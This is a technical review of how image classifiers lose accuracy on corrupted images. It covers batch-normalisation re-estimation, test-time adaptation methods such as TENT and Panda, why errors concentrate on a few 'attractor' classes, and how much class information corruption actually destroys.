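ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of clean ImageNet images correctly, but only 39.2% of the corrupted images in ImageNet-C. Re-estimating the mean and variance of each feature on corrupted images raises the second figure to 50.7%, which recovers about 31% of the lost accuracy. Schneider and colleagues, who report these results, conclude that changes in these statistics can explain most of the loss, which is a stronger claim than the results support. They also found that networks made more errors where the statistics had shifted further, and that this remained true after re-estimation. Corruptions that shift the statistics a lot therefore also do damage that re-estimation doesn't repair.

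*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result with just 32 corrupted images. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.7% for ResNet-50 and from 35.4% to 45.5% for a VGG-19. Replacing only one of the two statistics lowered ResNet-50's accuracy below its original 39.2%, to 37.2% with only the mean replaced and 34.2% with only the variance replaced.

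### CIFAR-10-C by severity and corruption

Guha Majumdar and Saha re-estimated the statistics of their WideResNet-28-10 from each batch of 200 test images. The table gives accuracy averaged over the 15 corruptions.

| Severity | Stored statistics | Re-estimated | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 81.3% | 88.3% | 7.0 |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 11.6 |
| 4 | 67.6% | 83.4% | 15.7 |
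| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 23.1 |

Between severities 1 and 5, accuracy falls by 30 points with the stored statistics and by 11 with the re-estimated ones. In this network, nearly two thirds of the extra loss at high severity therefore comes from a mismatch that re-estimation can repair. Re-estimation raised accuracy by an average of 25.9 points for noise, 14.4 for blur, 7.3 for the digital corruptions and 4.6 for weather. Accuracy on impulse noise at severity 5, the hardest condition, rose from 27.1% to 63.7%.

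Re-estimation lowered accuracy in seven of the 75 conditions: brightness at severities 1 to 3, fog at 1 and 2, and contrast and defocus blur at 1. The losses were small, for example 0.8 points for brightness at severity 1. Burns and Steinhardt found a likely reason. When they re-estimated the statistics of a WideResNet-40-2 on clean CIFAR-10 test images, its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.8%. The stored statistics came from randomly cropped training images, many with black padding at the edges, which the test images lack.

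Computing the new statistics from test images with the same random cropping returned clean accuracy to 94.8%. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which re-estimation had raised from 72.3% to 83.6%, rose further to 86.7%. Cropping therefore increased the share of lost accuracy recovered from 50% to 64%. Re-estimation also roughly halved the expected calibration error on CIFAR-10-C, from 21.5% to 11.3%.

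The harm can be much larger in a small network with few test images. Benz and colleagues tested a ResNet-20 at severity 3, again using 32 images, and trained the same architecture on each corruption for comparison.

| Corruption | Stored statistics | Re-estimated | Trained on the corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% |
| Shot noise | 46.3% | 63.7% | 88.4% |
| Glass blur | 51.2% | 62.5% | 87.6% |
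| Motion blur | 65.9% | 75.6% | 90.4% |
| Impulse noise | 59.2% | 66.4% | 91.5% |
| Zoom blur | 71.8% | 78.9% | 90.9% |
| Pixelation | 73.1% | 77.9% | 90.7% |
| Contrast | 80.6% | 80.6% | 91.6% |
| Defocus blur | 83.1% | 83.0% | 91.7% |
| Snow | 76.7% | 70.4% | 90.0% |
| JPEG compression | 76.1% | 68.8% | 86.4% |
| Brightness | 90.4% | 82.6% | 91.6% |

Under Gaussian noise, re-estimating the statistics closed about half of the gap to the network trained on that noise. Under snow, JPEG compression and brightness, it lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points, perhaps partly because the mean was poorly estimated. Averaged over all corruptions and severities, this network's accuracy was 68.2% with the stored statistics, 73.0% with both the mean and variance replaced, and 79.3% with only the variance replaced. A ResNet-56 did about equally well with both replaced (81.4%) and with only the variance replaced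 (81.6%). Replacing only the mean raised each network's accuracy by just 1 point. On CIFAR-10-C, the change in scale therefore seems to do more harm than the shift in the mean.

Most of the gain from correcting the statistics comes from the early layers. When Benz and colleagues replaced the statistics in the first third of a ResNet-18, its accuracy rose from 73.9% to 83.1%, close to the 84.3% it reached with all of them replaced. Replacing only those in the last third gave 73.5%. Nado and colleagues similarly found that correcting only the last batch normalisation layer was worse than correcting none. By that depth, the distorted responses have already passed through several ReLUs, and a new mean and scale can't restore the values the ReLUs set to zero.

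### What re-estimation leaves unrepaired

Batch normalisation applies the same scale and shift to a channel in every image, so it can't reduce the overlap between two classes in that channel. Re-estimating its statistics can still prevent further overlap in later layers. If corruption pushes the responses of both classes below zero, for example, the next ReLU sets them all to zero, which removes the difference between the classes. Re-estimation corrects the responses before they reach the ReLU and so preserves the difference.

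A channel can have the right overall mean and variance but the wrong values for individual classes. If two equally common classes with the same spread swapped places in a channel, its mean and variance would stay the same. Burns and Steinhardt make this objection to the usual argument for matching feature distributions, which assumes that the classes will line up once the overall distributions do.

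Correlations between channels can also change. Suppose two channels are uncorrelated on clean images but have a correlation of 0.8 on corrupted ones. Re-estimation gives each channel a variance of 1, but their sum has a variance of 3.6 instead of 2, and their difference has a variance of 0.4 instead of 2. A later batch normalisation layer can rescale such sums, but the classifier's last layer has no normalisation after it. Nado and colleagues compared the covariance of a ResNet-20's features in training and on corrupted images, and found that re-estimation brought the two closer but did not make them equal.

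Corruption may also change the shape of the distribution. Fuchs, Knoll and Pernkopf (2021), in *Distribution Mismatch Correction for Improved Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, sorted all the responses in a layer and moved each one toward the value that usually has the same rank in training. This raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-20 with batch normalisation from 73.0% to 76.3% over 19 corruptions. But the procedure also corrects the scale. In a version of the network that already rescales each image separately, average accuracy barely changed, from 77.9% to 77.8%, though accuracy under Gaussian noise rose by 2.7 points. Shape therefore seems to matter little on average, at least when all the channels are pooled.

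Re-estimation can lower accuracy when the change differs between parts of an image. Burns and Steinhardt replaced the outer three quarters of each CIFAR-10 image with a black border. Re-estimation lowered accuracy on these images from 65.0% with stored statistics to 52.5%, because the border distorted the statistics for the part that still showed the object. Benz and colleagues found that re-estimation also made the network less robust to adversarial perturbations, which shift each image in a different direction.

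### Small and uneven test batches

Using statistics from corrupted ImageNet-C images alone, ResNet-50 needed about eight images to improve on its earlier performance, and the gains levelled off after 16 to 32. On six CIFAR-10-C corruptions at severities 3 and 5, Guha Majumdar and Saha's WideResNet reached 82.3% accuracy with batches of 32, 83.4% with 128 and 83.6% with 512. Batch size therefore matters little above a few dozen images, provided the batch contains a normal mix of classes.

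An uneven mix of classes is a more serious problem. Burns and Steinhardt re-estimated the statistics on CIFAR-10-C images from only some of the ten classes. Accuracy fell as they removed classes, to below 50% with a single class. As with re-centring, the new mean reflects the class as well as the corruption. Accuracy stayed high when they kept the stored statistics in the last 16 of the network's 37 batch normalisation layers. Early channels respond to edges and colours that occur in every class, whereas later ones respond more to particular classes.

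### Networks that store no statistics

A network that stores no statistics would keep its accuracy on corrupted images if wrong stored statistics were the only problem. Group normalisation stores none, because it computes the mean and variance of each group of channels separately for each image. Fuchs and colleagues compared it with batch normalisation in a ResNet-20.

| Images | Batch normalisation | Group normalisation |
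|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| 19 corruptions, average | 73.0% | 77.9% |
| Contrast | 73.9% | 88.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 51.2% | 60.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.8% | 76.7% |

Reducing contrast lowers the accuracy of the network with group normalisation by less than 1 point. So most of the damage from lower contrast seems to come from activations having the wrong scale, which normalising each image separately can correct. Gaussian noise still lowers this network's accuracy by 28 points.

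On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 has a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7% with stored batch statistics, 72.4% with group normalisation, and 62.2% with re-estimated batch statistics. Schneider and colleagues argue that networks without batch normalisation undergo a similar internal shift, which is harder to correct because it isn't isolated in a few stored numbers.

Vision transformers use layer normalisation, which normalises each patch's vector using the mean and variance of its own features. Layer normalisation doesn't remove a shift that affects the same feature in every image. Adding 1 to one of 768 features changes their mean by 0.0013, so nearly all of the shift remains. Athreya and Rosen's transformer stored no statistics, yet its accuracy fell from 95.8% on clean images to 68.3% under the strongest Gaussian noise.

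*On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measured how much of the change that corruption causes in a model's patch features is common to all images. The share was modest in the first layers and vanished in deeper ones, so a common correction could do little for individual patches. Correction worked much better on features averaged over the patches, probably because averaging cancels much of the change that differs between patches. The accuracy of a linear probe that sorted these averages into five scene types fell from 94.5% to 57.6% on corrupted images, and a statistical correction raised it to 84.0%.

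Re-estimation also stops helping networks with very broad training data. It lowered the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet from 66.6% to 56.7%. The same architecture pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images started at 51.7% and improved by only 0.1 points, and a larger version got 1.6 points worse. Nado and colleagues saw a similar failure in a network pretrained on 300 million images, and suggest that its stored statistics already reflected many images resembling the corrupted ones.

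### Test-time adaptation in 2025 and 2026

Most current test-time adaptation methods adjust the learned scale γ and shift β of the normalisation layers, according to *Ramen* (2026). This also works in transformers, which have γ and β but no stored statistics. *Mint* (2025) adapted the image encoder of a vision-language transformer and reached 71.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by updating all the layer normalisation layers. Updating the last block, its dense layers or the patch-encoding layer instead gave only 63% to 64%.

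TENT, a widely used method from 2021, re-estimates the batch statistics and then adjusts γ and β by gradient descent to make the predictions more confident. In tests by Guha Majumdar and Saha, it raised the WideResNet's accuracy by 13.3 points on average, compared with 12.2 for re-estimation alone, so most of the benefit on CIFAR-10-C comes from the new statistics. TENT remained stable over a stream of 256 batches with changing corruptions.

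Adaptation is much less reliable when images arrive one at a time. *The Batch Size Can Be One* tested TENT this way on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, using a WideResNet-28-10. Accuracy was 46.7%, compared with 56.5% for the same architecture without adaptation, and fell to 15.7% when TENT continued from one corruption to the next without a reset. Three newer methods that also reward confident predictions were tested on ImageNet-C fog, using a ResNet-50 with group normalisation. Their accuracy fell below 5% in 66, 33 and 62 of 100 runs, respectively.

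Before any test images arrive, the paper's own method, OriTTA, calculates a target point for each class from the last layer's weights and one artificial image per class. It then adjusts γ and β to move selected features toward the target of their predicted class. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 73.4%, 6 points lower than simple re-estimation achieved with batches of 200. It never collapsed in the 100 fog runs.

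OriTTA also keeps one image for each predicted class and regularly reclassifies them. If more than a quarter of them get the same label, it restores the original network. This check detects a typical failure of adaptation, in which the network reinforces its own mistakes until it assigns nearly everything to a few classes.

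## Why predictions on corrupted images converge on a few classes

When classifiers mislabel corrupted images, they usually assign most of them to a few classes, a tendency called prediction bias. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured the accuracy of a ResNet-56 on each CIFAR-10 class. Its average accuracy fell from 93.7% on clean images to 41.6% under Gaussian noise. Accuracy on frogs (class 7 in the paper, which counts from 1) stayed far above accuracy on the other classes, but the network also labeled many images of other classes as frogs. The high accuracy on frogs is partly a by-product of the bias, since a network that labeled every image a frog would get all the frogs right.

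On clean images, by contrast, cats and dogs were the hardest classes, mainly because the network confused them with each other. A ResNet-56 with 92.9% accuracy overall got 83.7% of the cats right. It mistook cats for dogs about as often as dogs for cats, as happens when two classes overlap. But under noise, many images of other classes were labeled "frog" while few frogs were labeled as something else, which suggests that noise shifts the features in a consistent direction. Under most corruptions, dogs replaced cats as the class with the lowest accuracy, most clearly under frost and pixelation.

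### Attractor classes

The favoured class depends on the corruption. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) had four models label CIFAR-10 images altered by the benchmark's 15 corruptions at severities 1, 3 and 5. They use "attractor class" for a class that is wrongly assigned to images from many other classes. Strong noise often increased the share of images labelled "frog", and blur often increased the share labelled "cat". Pixelation concentrated the labels in a few classes, while brightness hardly changed their distribution. The labels were often more concentrated at higher severity. One of the four models was CLIP, so not all of them were trained strictly on clean images, but the frog result agrees with that of Benz and colleagues.

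Images of pure noise, with no photograph underneath, produce an even more extreme bias. Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*, found that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 labelled nearly all such images "bird". The same happened after retraining from different starting weights, and with other architectures such as VGG-16. A network trained only on cats and dogs labelled every noise image "cat".

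Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, gave a million noise images to a network that classified 99.2% of MNIST digits correctly. The network labelled most of the noise images "8". They also gave a million artificial patterns to seven ImageNet networks. SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet each put every pattern into a single class, while ResNet-152 used 436 of the 1,000 classes. The patterns were only 32 pixels across and the networks were trained on images 224 pixels across, so the difference in size may have contributed to the result.

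People make mistakes on distorted images too, but their mistakes are more spread out. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compares neural networks' responses with about 83,000 human responses to photographs in 16 categories, with 12 kinds of distortion including low contrast, rotation and noise. For each pair of classes, the study measured how often each was mistaken for the other. The two rates differed in 71% of pairs for people and 54% for networks, but where they differed, the average difference was more than three times as large for networks.

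The networks in this comparison had no single default class either. Caglar and colleagues scored how consistently the most wrong predictions went to the same class across distortions. The networks scored between 0.21 and 0.46, and people scored 0.73. People favoured one class more consistently than the networks did, but less strongly. In a separate test on ImageNet-C, the networks' wrong predictions were concentrated on the equivalent of about 4 to 24 classes, compared with about 46 in a simulation with the same error rates but more evenly spread errors.

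### How the image loses influence on the output

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) propose that as an image becomes less like the training data, a network's output depends less on the image and approaches the best guess the network could make without seeing it.

After training, a layer's weight matrix responds strongly to a limited set of directions, and the features of training images lie mostly in those directions. The features of a corrupted image lie partly outside them, so the layer's output is smaller. Suppose a layer doubles the first of two features and reduces the second to a tenth. A clean feature vector (1, 0) and a corrupted one (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1 before the layer, but afterward the clean one has length 2 and the corrupted one about 1.2.

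The loss can build up from layer to layer. If each of four layers passes on 60% of what it would pass on for a clean image, only 13% remains at the end. The layers also add constants that are the same for every image, such as the b(k) in the last layer. As the part that depends on the image shrinks, these constants determine more of the output.

Kang and colleagues use the term "optimal constant solution" for the single output that would give the lowest average loss over the training set if the model couldn't see the image. For the negative log-likelihood, the usual loss for classifiers, this output gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. In CIFAR-10, that is 10% for every class.

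A network's constant terms may encode this guess because of how training begins. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) found that networks learn the average of the correct outputs early in training, before they learn to use the details of the input, and that the constant terms drive this early learning.

### Tests on CIFAR-10

Kang and colleagues tested each step on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, using images with increasing amounts of noise. They measured the size of a layer's response before adding the constant, relative to its size on training images:

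average of ‖Wφ(x)‖² on noisy images / average of ‖Wφ(x)‖² on training images

where φ(x) is the layer's input and W its weight matrix. In the later layers this ratio fell as the noise increased, and it fell further with each layer. The share of the features lying in the directions to which the weights respond most strongly also fell.

Researchers isolated the effect of the constants by setting the image-dependent part to zero near the end of the network and running the remaining layers. The output closely matched the best constant guess. The trends were similar in versions of AlexNet with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither, and in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and artistic renditions. The effect therefore doesn't depend on mismatched batch statistics, although these could add to it.

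Kang and colleagues tested networks that predict a number together with its uncertainty. For these networks, the best constant guess has a high uncertainty, and the predicted uncertainty rose as the images became less familiar. This ruled out the simpler explanation that unfamiliar images just make all of a network's outputs smaller, which would also flatten the softmax probabilities.

Another experiment changed the reward instead of the network's design. The network predicted the reward for each possible answer: +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Without seeing the image, the expected reward for naming any one class is

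0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

so the best constant policy is to decline. As Kang and colleagues added noise to pictures of cars, the predicted rewards moved toward these values and the network declined more often. An ordinary classifier has no such option and keeps naming classes.

Across eight datasets, including CIFAR-10-C, outputs moved closer to the best constant guess as the test images became easier to distinguish from the training images. For classifiers, Kang and colleagues measured the distance as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities and the constant guess. With ten equally common classes, this is

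log 10 − average entropy of the predictions

which measures only how unsure the network is. It doesn't depend on which class has the highest probability, so the finding shows that predictions become less certain but not that they converge on one class.

### The theorem and the exceptions

The paper's mathematical analysis covers a much simpler case than a CIFAR-10 classifier. It assumes two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a ReLU network without bias terms or normalisation, trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier work had shown that such training favours solutions with small weights, and that in deep, wide networks these solutions have weight matrices of low rank, so each matrix's output depends on only a few directions in its input.

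The theorem says that each layer of a sufficiently deep and wide network has one direction that the features must largely follow to produce a large output. If the features of unfamiliar images have an average component of at most ε in that direction, in any one layer, then

average size of the output ≲ C × (ε + δ)

where C is a constant and δ is a term that depends on the depth of the network but not on ε. The output is therefore guaranteed to be small only if δ is small too. The theorem also doesn't prove that corrupted images miss the required direction. Kang and colleagues argue that they probably do, because training never rewarded the network for handling them.

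Another result is that when a model adds a constant b to its output, b is proportional to the sum of the labels of the margin points, which are the training examples closest to the boundary. If 60 of 100 margin points have the label +1 and the other 40 have −1, the sum is 20, and b favours the +1 class even if the whole training set is balanced. Such a constant matches the best constant guess only if the margin points contain the classes in the same proportions as the training set.

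Kang and colleagues report an exception for adversarial perturbations. Perturbed MNIST digits produced larger features than clean digits in every layer, and the outputs moved away from the constant guess. This is expected, because adversarial perturbations target the directions in which a network is most sensitive.

The other exception was a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Gaussian blur made its features smaller and moved its predictions toward the constant guess, as expected, but impulse noise made the features larger and the predicted ages higher. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to use uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles, and that the noise resembled this texture.

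The theory also doesn't apply to all networks. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) finds that regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation can give increasingly extreme answers far from the training data. It argues that the constant guess is more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling answer than an extreme one.

### Nearly equal probabilities with one winner

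Even when the outputs approach 10% for every class, a classifier can predict one class very often, because the prediction depends only on which score is highest, however small its lead. Suppose a classifier has three classes with constants of 0.2, 0 and 0, and an image of class 2 adds evidence only to the score of class 2. If corruption reduces that evidence below 0.2, the classifier predicts class 1.

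| Evidence for class 2 | Scores | Probabilities | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2, 5, 0 | <0.01, 0.99, <0.01 | Class 2 |
| 1 | 0.2, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.55, 0.20 | Class 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | Class 1 |

When the evidence has shrunk to 0.1, the probabilities are nearly equal, but class 1 still has the highest. The classifier would also assign class 1 to an image of class 3 with equally weak evidence, so it would give every image the same label even though the probabilities for each image are nearly equal.

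The classifier in the example stays correct until the evidence drops below 0.2, by which point its confidence has fallen from 99% to about 35%. Fading evidence should therefore make a network unsure before it makes many mistakes. But on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy falls faster than confidence. Small constants and fading evidence can't produce this pattern by themselves, though larger constants or random changes in the scores could cause errors earlier.

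### Corruption that resembles a class

A rival explanation is that corruption adds something the network treats as evidence for particular classes. If it adds 6 to the score of class 1 in the same example, the scores for a class 2 image become 6.2, 5 and 0. The classifier then predicts class 1 with a probability of 77%, even though the score for class 2 is still 5.

The age-estimation network is the clearest case, but Islam and colleagues describe similar effects in single CIFAR-10 images. A bird under heavy noise came to resemble a frog among plants, and a dog whose fur had lost its contrast came to resemble a black cat. These interpretations of particular images are plausible, but they don't show what the networks responded to. The corruption also doesn't have to look like the predicted class to a person. For example, noise raises the average output of many ReLU units, and a later layer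 may have learned to associate that pattern of activity with frogs.

Borji and Lin showed that even pure noise can slightly resemble a class. They averaged the noise images that a CIFAR-10 network had assigned to each class, and used the ten averages as templates for classifying real photographs. The templates were 23.7% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing and 28.7% for templates made from the training photographs. The network had therefore responded to faint class patterns in the noise. These patterns explain why one noise image is more likely than another to be called a bird, but not why the network assigns most noise images to the same class.

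Dai tested whether constants could explain the preference for "bird". If noise images activated none of the network's filters, the last layer would receive almost nothing and the network would predict the class with the largest constant. But "bird" did not have the largest constant, and the features contributed substantially to the scores. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation for those networks. It doesn't fully rule out the version that Kang and colleagues propose, because constants in earlier layers also produce features, which affect the scores through the last layer's weights.

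The preference for "bird" persisted after retraining and a change of architecture, so it probably comes from the training data. This is consistent with noise resembling something in the bird photographs, but Dai found no direct evidence of that. Constants could also favour the same class each time, since they depend on the training examples closest to the boundary.

### Subtracting an average corruption feature

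Deng, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Panda*, tried to remove the part of the features that comes from the corruption. They used CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its features with the features of phrases such as "a photo of a frog". Their measure of prediction bias is

Σ |p(c) − q(c)|, summing over all classes

where p(c) is the average probability the model assigns to class c and q(c) is the true share of that class. If "frog" receives 37% on average and the other nine classes 7% each, the bias is 0.27 + 9 × 0.03 = 0.54. All 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C increased the bias at severity 5.

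This measure is calculated from probabilities, so it stays low when a classifier prefers one class by a tiny margin. In the three-class example with evidence of 0.1, every image goes to class 1, but the measure is only about 0.09 out of a maximum of 1.33. A large increase in the measure therefore supports the added-feature explanation more than the fading-evidence explanation.

To estimate what the corruption contributes, Panda cuts a batch of corrupted images into square patches, shuffles the patches of all the images together, and assembles them into new images. With 100 images per batch and 49 patches per image, it makes 10 scrambled images. These show no recognisable object but still contain the noise or blur. Panda averages their features and subtracts a multiple of the average from the features of each real image:

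d(i) = v(i) − βn

where v(i) is the feature vector of image i, n is the average for the scrambled images and β sets the strength of the correction.

Without any other adaptation, this raised CLIP's average accuracy from 59.0% to 61.6% on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 and from 31.8% to 33.4% on CIFAR-100-C. Panda reduced the prediction bias under all 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions. Averaging predictions over many slightly altered copies of each image, a common alternative, reduced the bias under only four corruptions and increased it under the other 11, probably because every copy still contained the corruption.

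Panda's correction helped more when combined with TENT, which can reinforce a bias by making predictions more confident. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 62.8% with TENT alone and 71.1% with both. Under Gaussian noise, TENT's accuracy rose slightly and then collapsed as the bias accumulated over the test images. With Panda added, the bias stayed lower and accuracy much higher.

Like re-centring, Panda on its own can't reduce the overlap between classes. The modest gain suggests that this correction repairs only a small part of the damage to CLIP. A better correction may be possible, because the average for the scrambled images also contains features that clean photographs share and features of the artificial edges between patches. Subtracting the average for scrambled clean images from it first would give a better estimate of the corruption's contribution.

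### What Panda's theorem models

Deng and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a single feature and two classes. The feature is the sum of a class part, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an independent corruption part with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The sign of the class part is the correct label, and the sign of the sum is the prediction. The accuracy is

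1/2 + (1/π) × arctan(1/s)

which is 75% for s = 1. Now subtract βn, where n has the same standard deviation as the corruption part and a correlation of r with it. The best choice is β = r, which reduces the corruption part to √(1 − r²) of its former size. With r = 0.8, it shrinks to 60% and the accuracy rises to about 83%.

Because the corruption part averages zero, it pushes images toward both classes equally often. The classifier makes errors but still gives each label to half the images, so the theorem describes added spread rather than prediction bias. A constant corruption part of +1 would model bias better. The classifier would then assign 84% of images to the positive class and classify 66% of all images correctly, and subtracting 1 would correct every error.

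The method also differs from the theorem in that it subtracts the same correction from every image in a batch, so it can't follow corruption that varies from image to image. The theorem fits better if all the images in a batch share the same corruption part, which varies only between batches. Each batch would then have its own bias, even though the average over many batches was zero.

Panda's success doesn't show that corruption adds a false feature, because subtraction would also help if corruption only weakened the evidence. In the three-class example, the scores for the weak class 2 image are 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Subtracting the constants leaves 0, 0.1 and 0, so class 2 has the highest score again.

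### Observations that would separate the two accounts

The length of the features is more informative than their direction. *Mint* reports that CLIP's features for different CIFAR-100-C images become more alike as corruption gets stronger, whether or not the images belong to the same class. Both accounts predict this. If each image's features consist of a shared part and an individual part, each of length 1, with all these parts at right angles to one another, the cosine similarity between two images is 0.5.

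| Case | Shared part | Individual part | Cosine similarity | Feature norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| Evidence fades | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.12 |
| Corruption adds a shared feature | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.24 |

The similarity rises to 0.8 in both cases, but the features get shorter in one and longer in the other. CLIP rescales its features to length 1 before comparing them, so their length has to be measured before that step.

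The same problem affects some measurements over many layers. Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, followed the average features of an image through successive layers of vision transformers and CLIP. The paths of clean and corrupted images became easier to tell apart as the corruption became more severe. The paper's two summary measures describe the steps between layers relative to the whole path. Neither measure would change if the features in every layer shrank or grew by the same factor, so they can't distinguish that kind of shrinkage from growth.

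Larger activations in the early layers would show that the corruption adds something the filters respond to. This must be true if the added-feature account is right, but it is also consistent with Kang and colleagues' account, since they found shrinkage mainly in the later layers. Telling the two accounts apart requires checking whether the extra activity persists to the last layer and points toward the weight vector of the favoured class.

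Confident errors are harder to explain by fading evidence. If the constants give every class a probability close to 10%, they can't explain why a network labels a noisy truck a frog with 95% confidence. At severity 5, Mahfoozi and colleagues' transformer had an accuracy of 50% and an average confidence of about 71%. Even if its confidence was 100% on every correct answer, it must have averaged at least about 42% on the wrong ones. Many of its errors therefore had much higher confidence than the constants alone would give. A proper test would measure confidence separately for errors that go to the favoured class, since it might be lower for those than for other errors.

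If constants determine the favoured class, every corruption should also lead to the same class once strong enough, because a network has only one set of constants. The shift from "frog" under noise to "cat" under blur, and the changing favourites that Caglar and colleagues found, fit the added-feature account better. These results aren't conclusive, because moderate corruptions may leave different remnants of the image, which could decide between classes with nearly equal constants.

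A more direct test would enlarge the part of the features that depends on the image. In the faded example, multiplying the evidence of 0.1 by 50 gives 5 again, and class 2 wins. If the corruption instead added 6 to the score of class 1, multiplying the 6 and the 5 by the same factor leaves class 1 ahead. The result could differ between corruptions even within one network, since blur shrank the age-estimation network's features and impulse noise enlarged them.

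## Whether the class information is lost or only misread

A network can misclassify a corrupted image because the image no longer shows what the object is, because the earlier layers don't pass that information on, or because the last layer misreads features that still contain it. Three accuracies tell these cases apart. For images corrupted at severity s:

- A(s) is the accuracy of the best possible classifier of the images.
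- P(s) is the accuracy of the best linear classifier of the clean-trained network's features.
- O(s) is the accuracy of the network's original last layer.

O can't exceed P, because the original last layer is itself a linear classifier of the features, and P can't exceed A. The network's error therefore has three parts:

1 − O = (1 − A) + (A − P) + (P − O)

For example, if A is 90%, P is 75% and O is 55%, the 45% error consists of 10 points that the corruption makes unavoidable, 15 points that arise before the last layer, and 20 points of misreading. A new last layer could remove only the 20 points of misreading.

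### Why processing can't add class information

P can't exceed A because the network computes the features from the image alone. If f turns an image x into features and g is any classifier of features, then g(f(x)) is also a classifier of images. The best classifier of images is therefore at least as accurate as the best classifier of features. Information theory has a more general version, the data-processing inequality:

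I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I(Y; X), the mutual information, is the amount by which seeing the image X reduces the uncertainty about the class Y.

If a corruption turned a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog into the same picture, no later step could tell them apart. A program that removes noise can make a picture look sharper, but the added detail comes from the program's training images. The program may still help a classifier trained on clean pictures by putting the surviving information into a form the classifier can use.

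Some corruptions destroy very little information. Lowering the contrast multiplies each pixel's difference from the mean colour by a constant c, and dividing by c reverses this, except for rounding error. If the faded image is stored in whole numbers from 0 to 255, each value can be off by up to 0.5. At severity 5, where c is 0.15, restoring the contrast enlarges this error to 3.3, or 0.013 on the 0-to-1 scale. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) added random errors of up to 0.02 to CIFAR-10 test images, and a WideResNet-28-10 trained on clean images lost only 1 point of accuracy. Nearly all the errors that low contrast causes are therefore avoidable.

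Pixelation destroys information. At severity 5, it leaves 1,200 (20 × 20 × 3) of the original 3,072 numbers in an image. But the missing numbers may not matter much for telling ten classes apart. A ResNet-20 that Benz and colleagues trained on pixelated images classified 90.7% correctly at severity 3, compared with 73.1% for one trained on clean images.

### Lower bounds from better classifiers

Nobody can calculate A(s) for photographs, since that would require knowing how likely every possible picture is in each class. But the best possible classifier is at least as accurate as any existing one, so every measured accuracy is a lower bound on A(s), apart from sampling error.

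At severity 5, re-estimating the normalisation statistics raised the average accuracy of Guha Majumdar and Saha's WideResNet from 56.5% to 79.6%, so at least 23 of the 43.5 points of error were avoidable. Results from broad augmentation also suggest that some error is avoidable. Soklaski and colleagues' network, trained with AugMix and random waves, averaged 90.1% accuracy over all severities.

Siedel and colleagues give the most detailed comparison for noise. They trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of uniform noise, which changes each pixel value by a random amount up to a fixed limit, and tested each network at every noise level. The table gives accuracies averaged over 20 training runs. Its second column gives the σ of Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, which is the limit divided by √3.

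| Limit of test noise | Equivalent σ | Clean-trained | Trained at 0.05 | Trained at 0.106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 91.7% | 90.4% | 86.1% |
| 0.03 | 0.017 | 89.2% | 90.7% | 86.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.029 | 84.1% | 90.8% | 86.7% |
| 0.07 | 0.040 | 76.7% | 90.1% | 87.3% |
| 0.106 | 0.061 | 59.3% | 83.8% | 88.2% |
| 0.15 | 0.087 | 37.5% | 65.3% | 86.1% |

The last three rows correspond roughly to severity 1, severity 2 and a level between severities 3 and 4 of the benchmark's Gaussian noise. At the strongest level, the clean-trained network loses 54 points and a network trained on noise recovers 49 of them, so most of the information the clean-trained network fails to use is still in the image.

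A noise-trained network's accuracy gives a useful lower bound on the class information left in an image only when the corruption is noise. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that ResNet-50s trained on some of the ImageNet-C corruptions were mostly robust only to those. Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network did much worse on foggy images than an ordinary one, so its score is a poor measure of how much class information those images retain. Even for noise, the bound depends on the network's architecture and limited training data, and a better network could raise it. The same is true of the top entry on a public leaderboard such as RobustBench.

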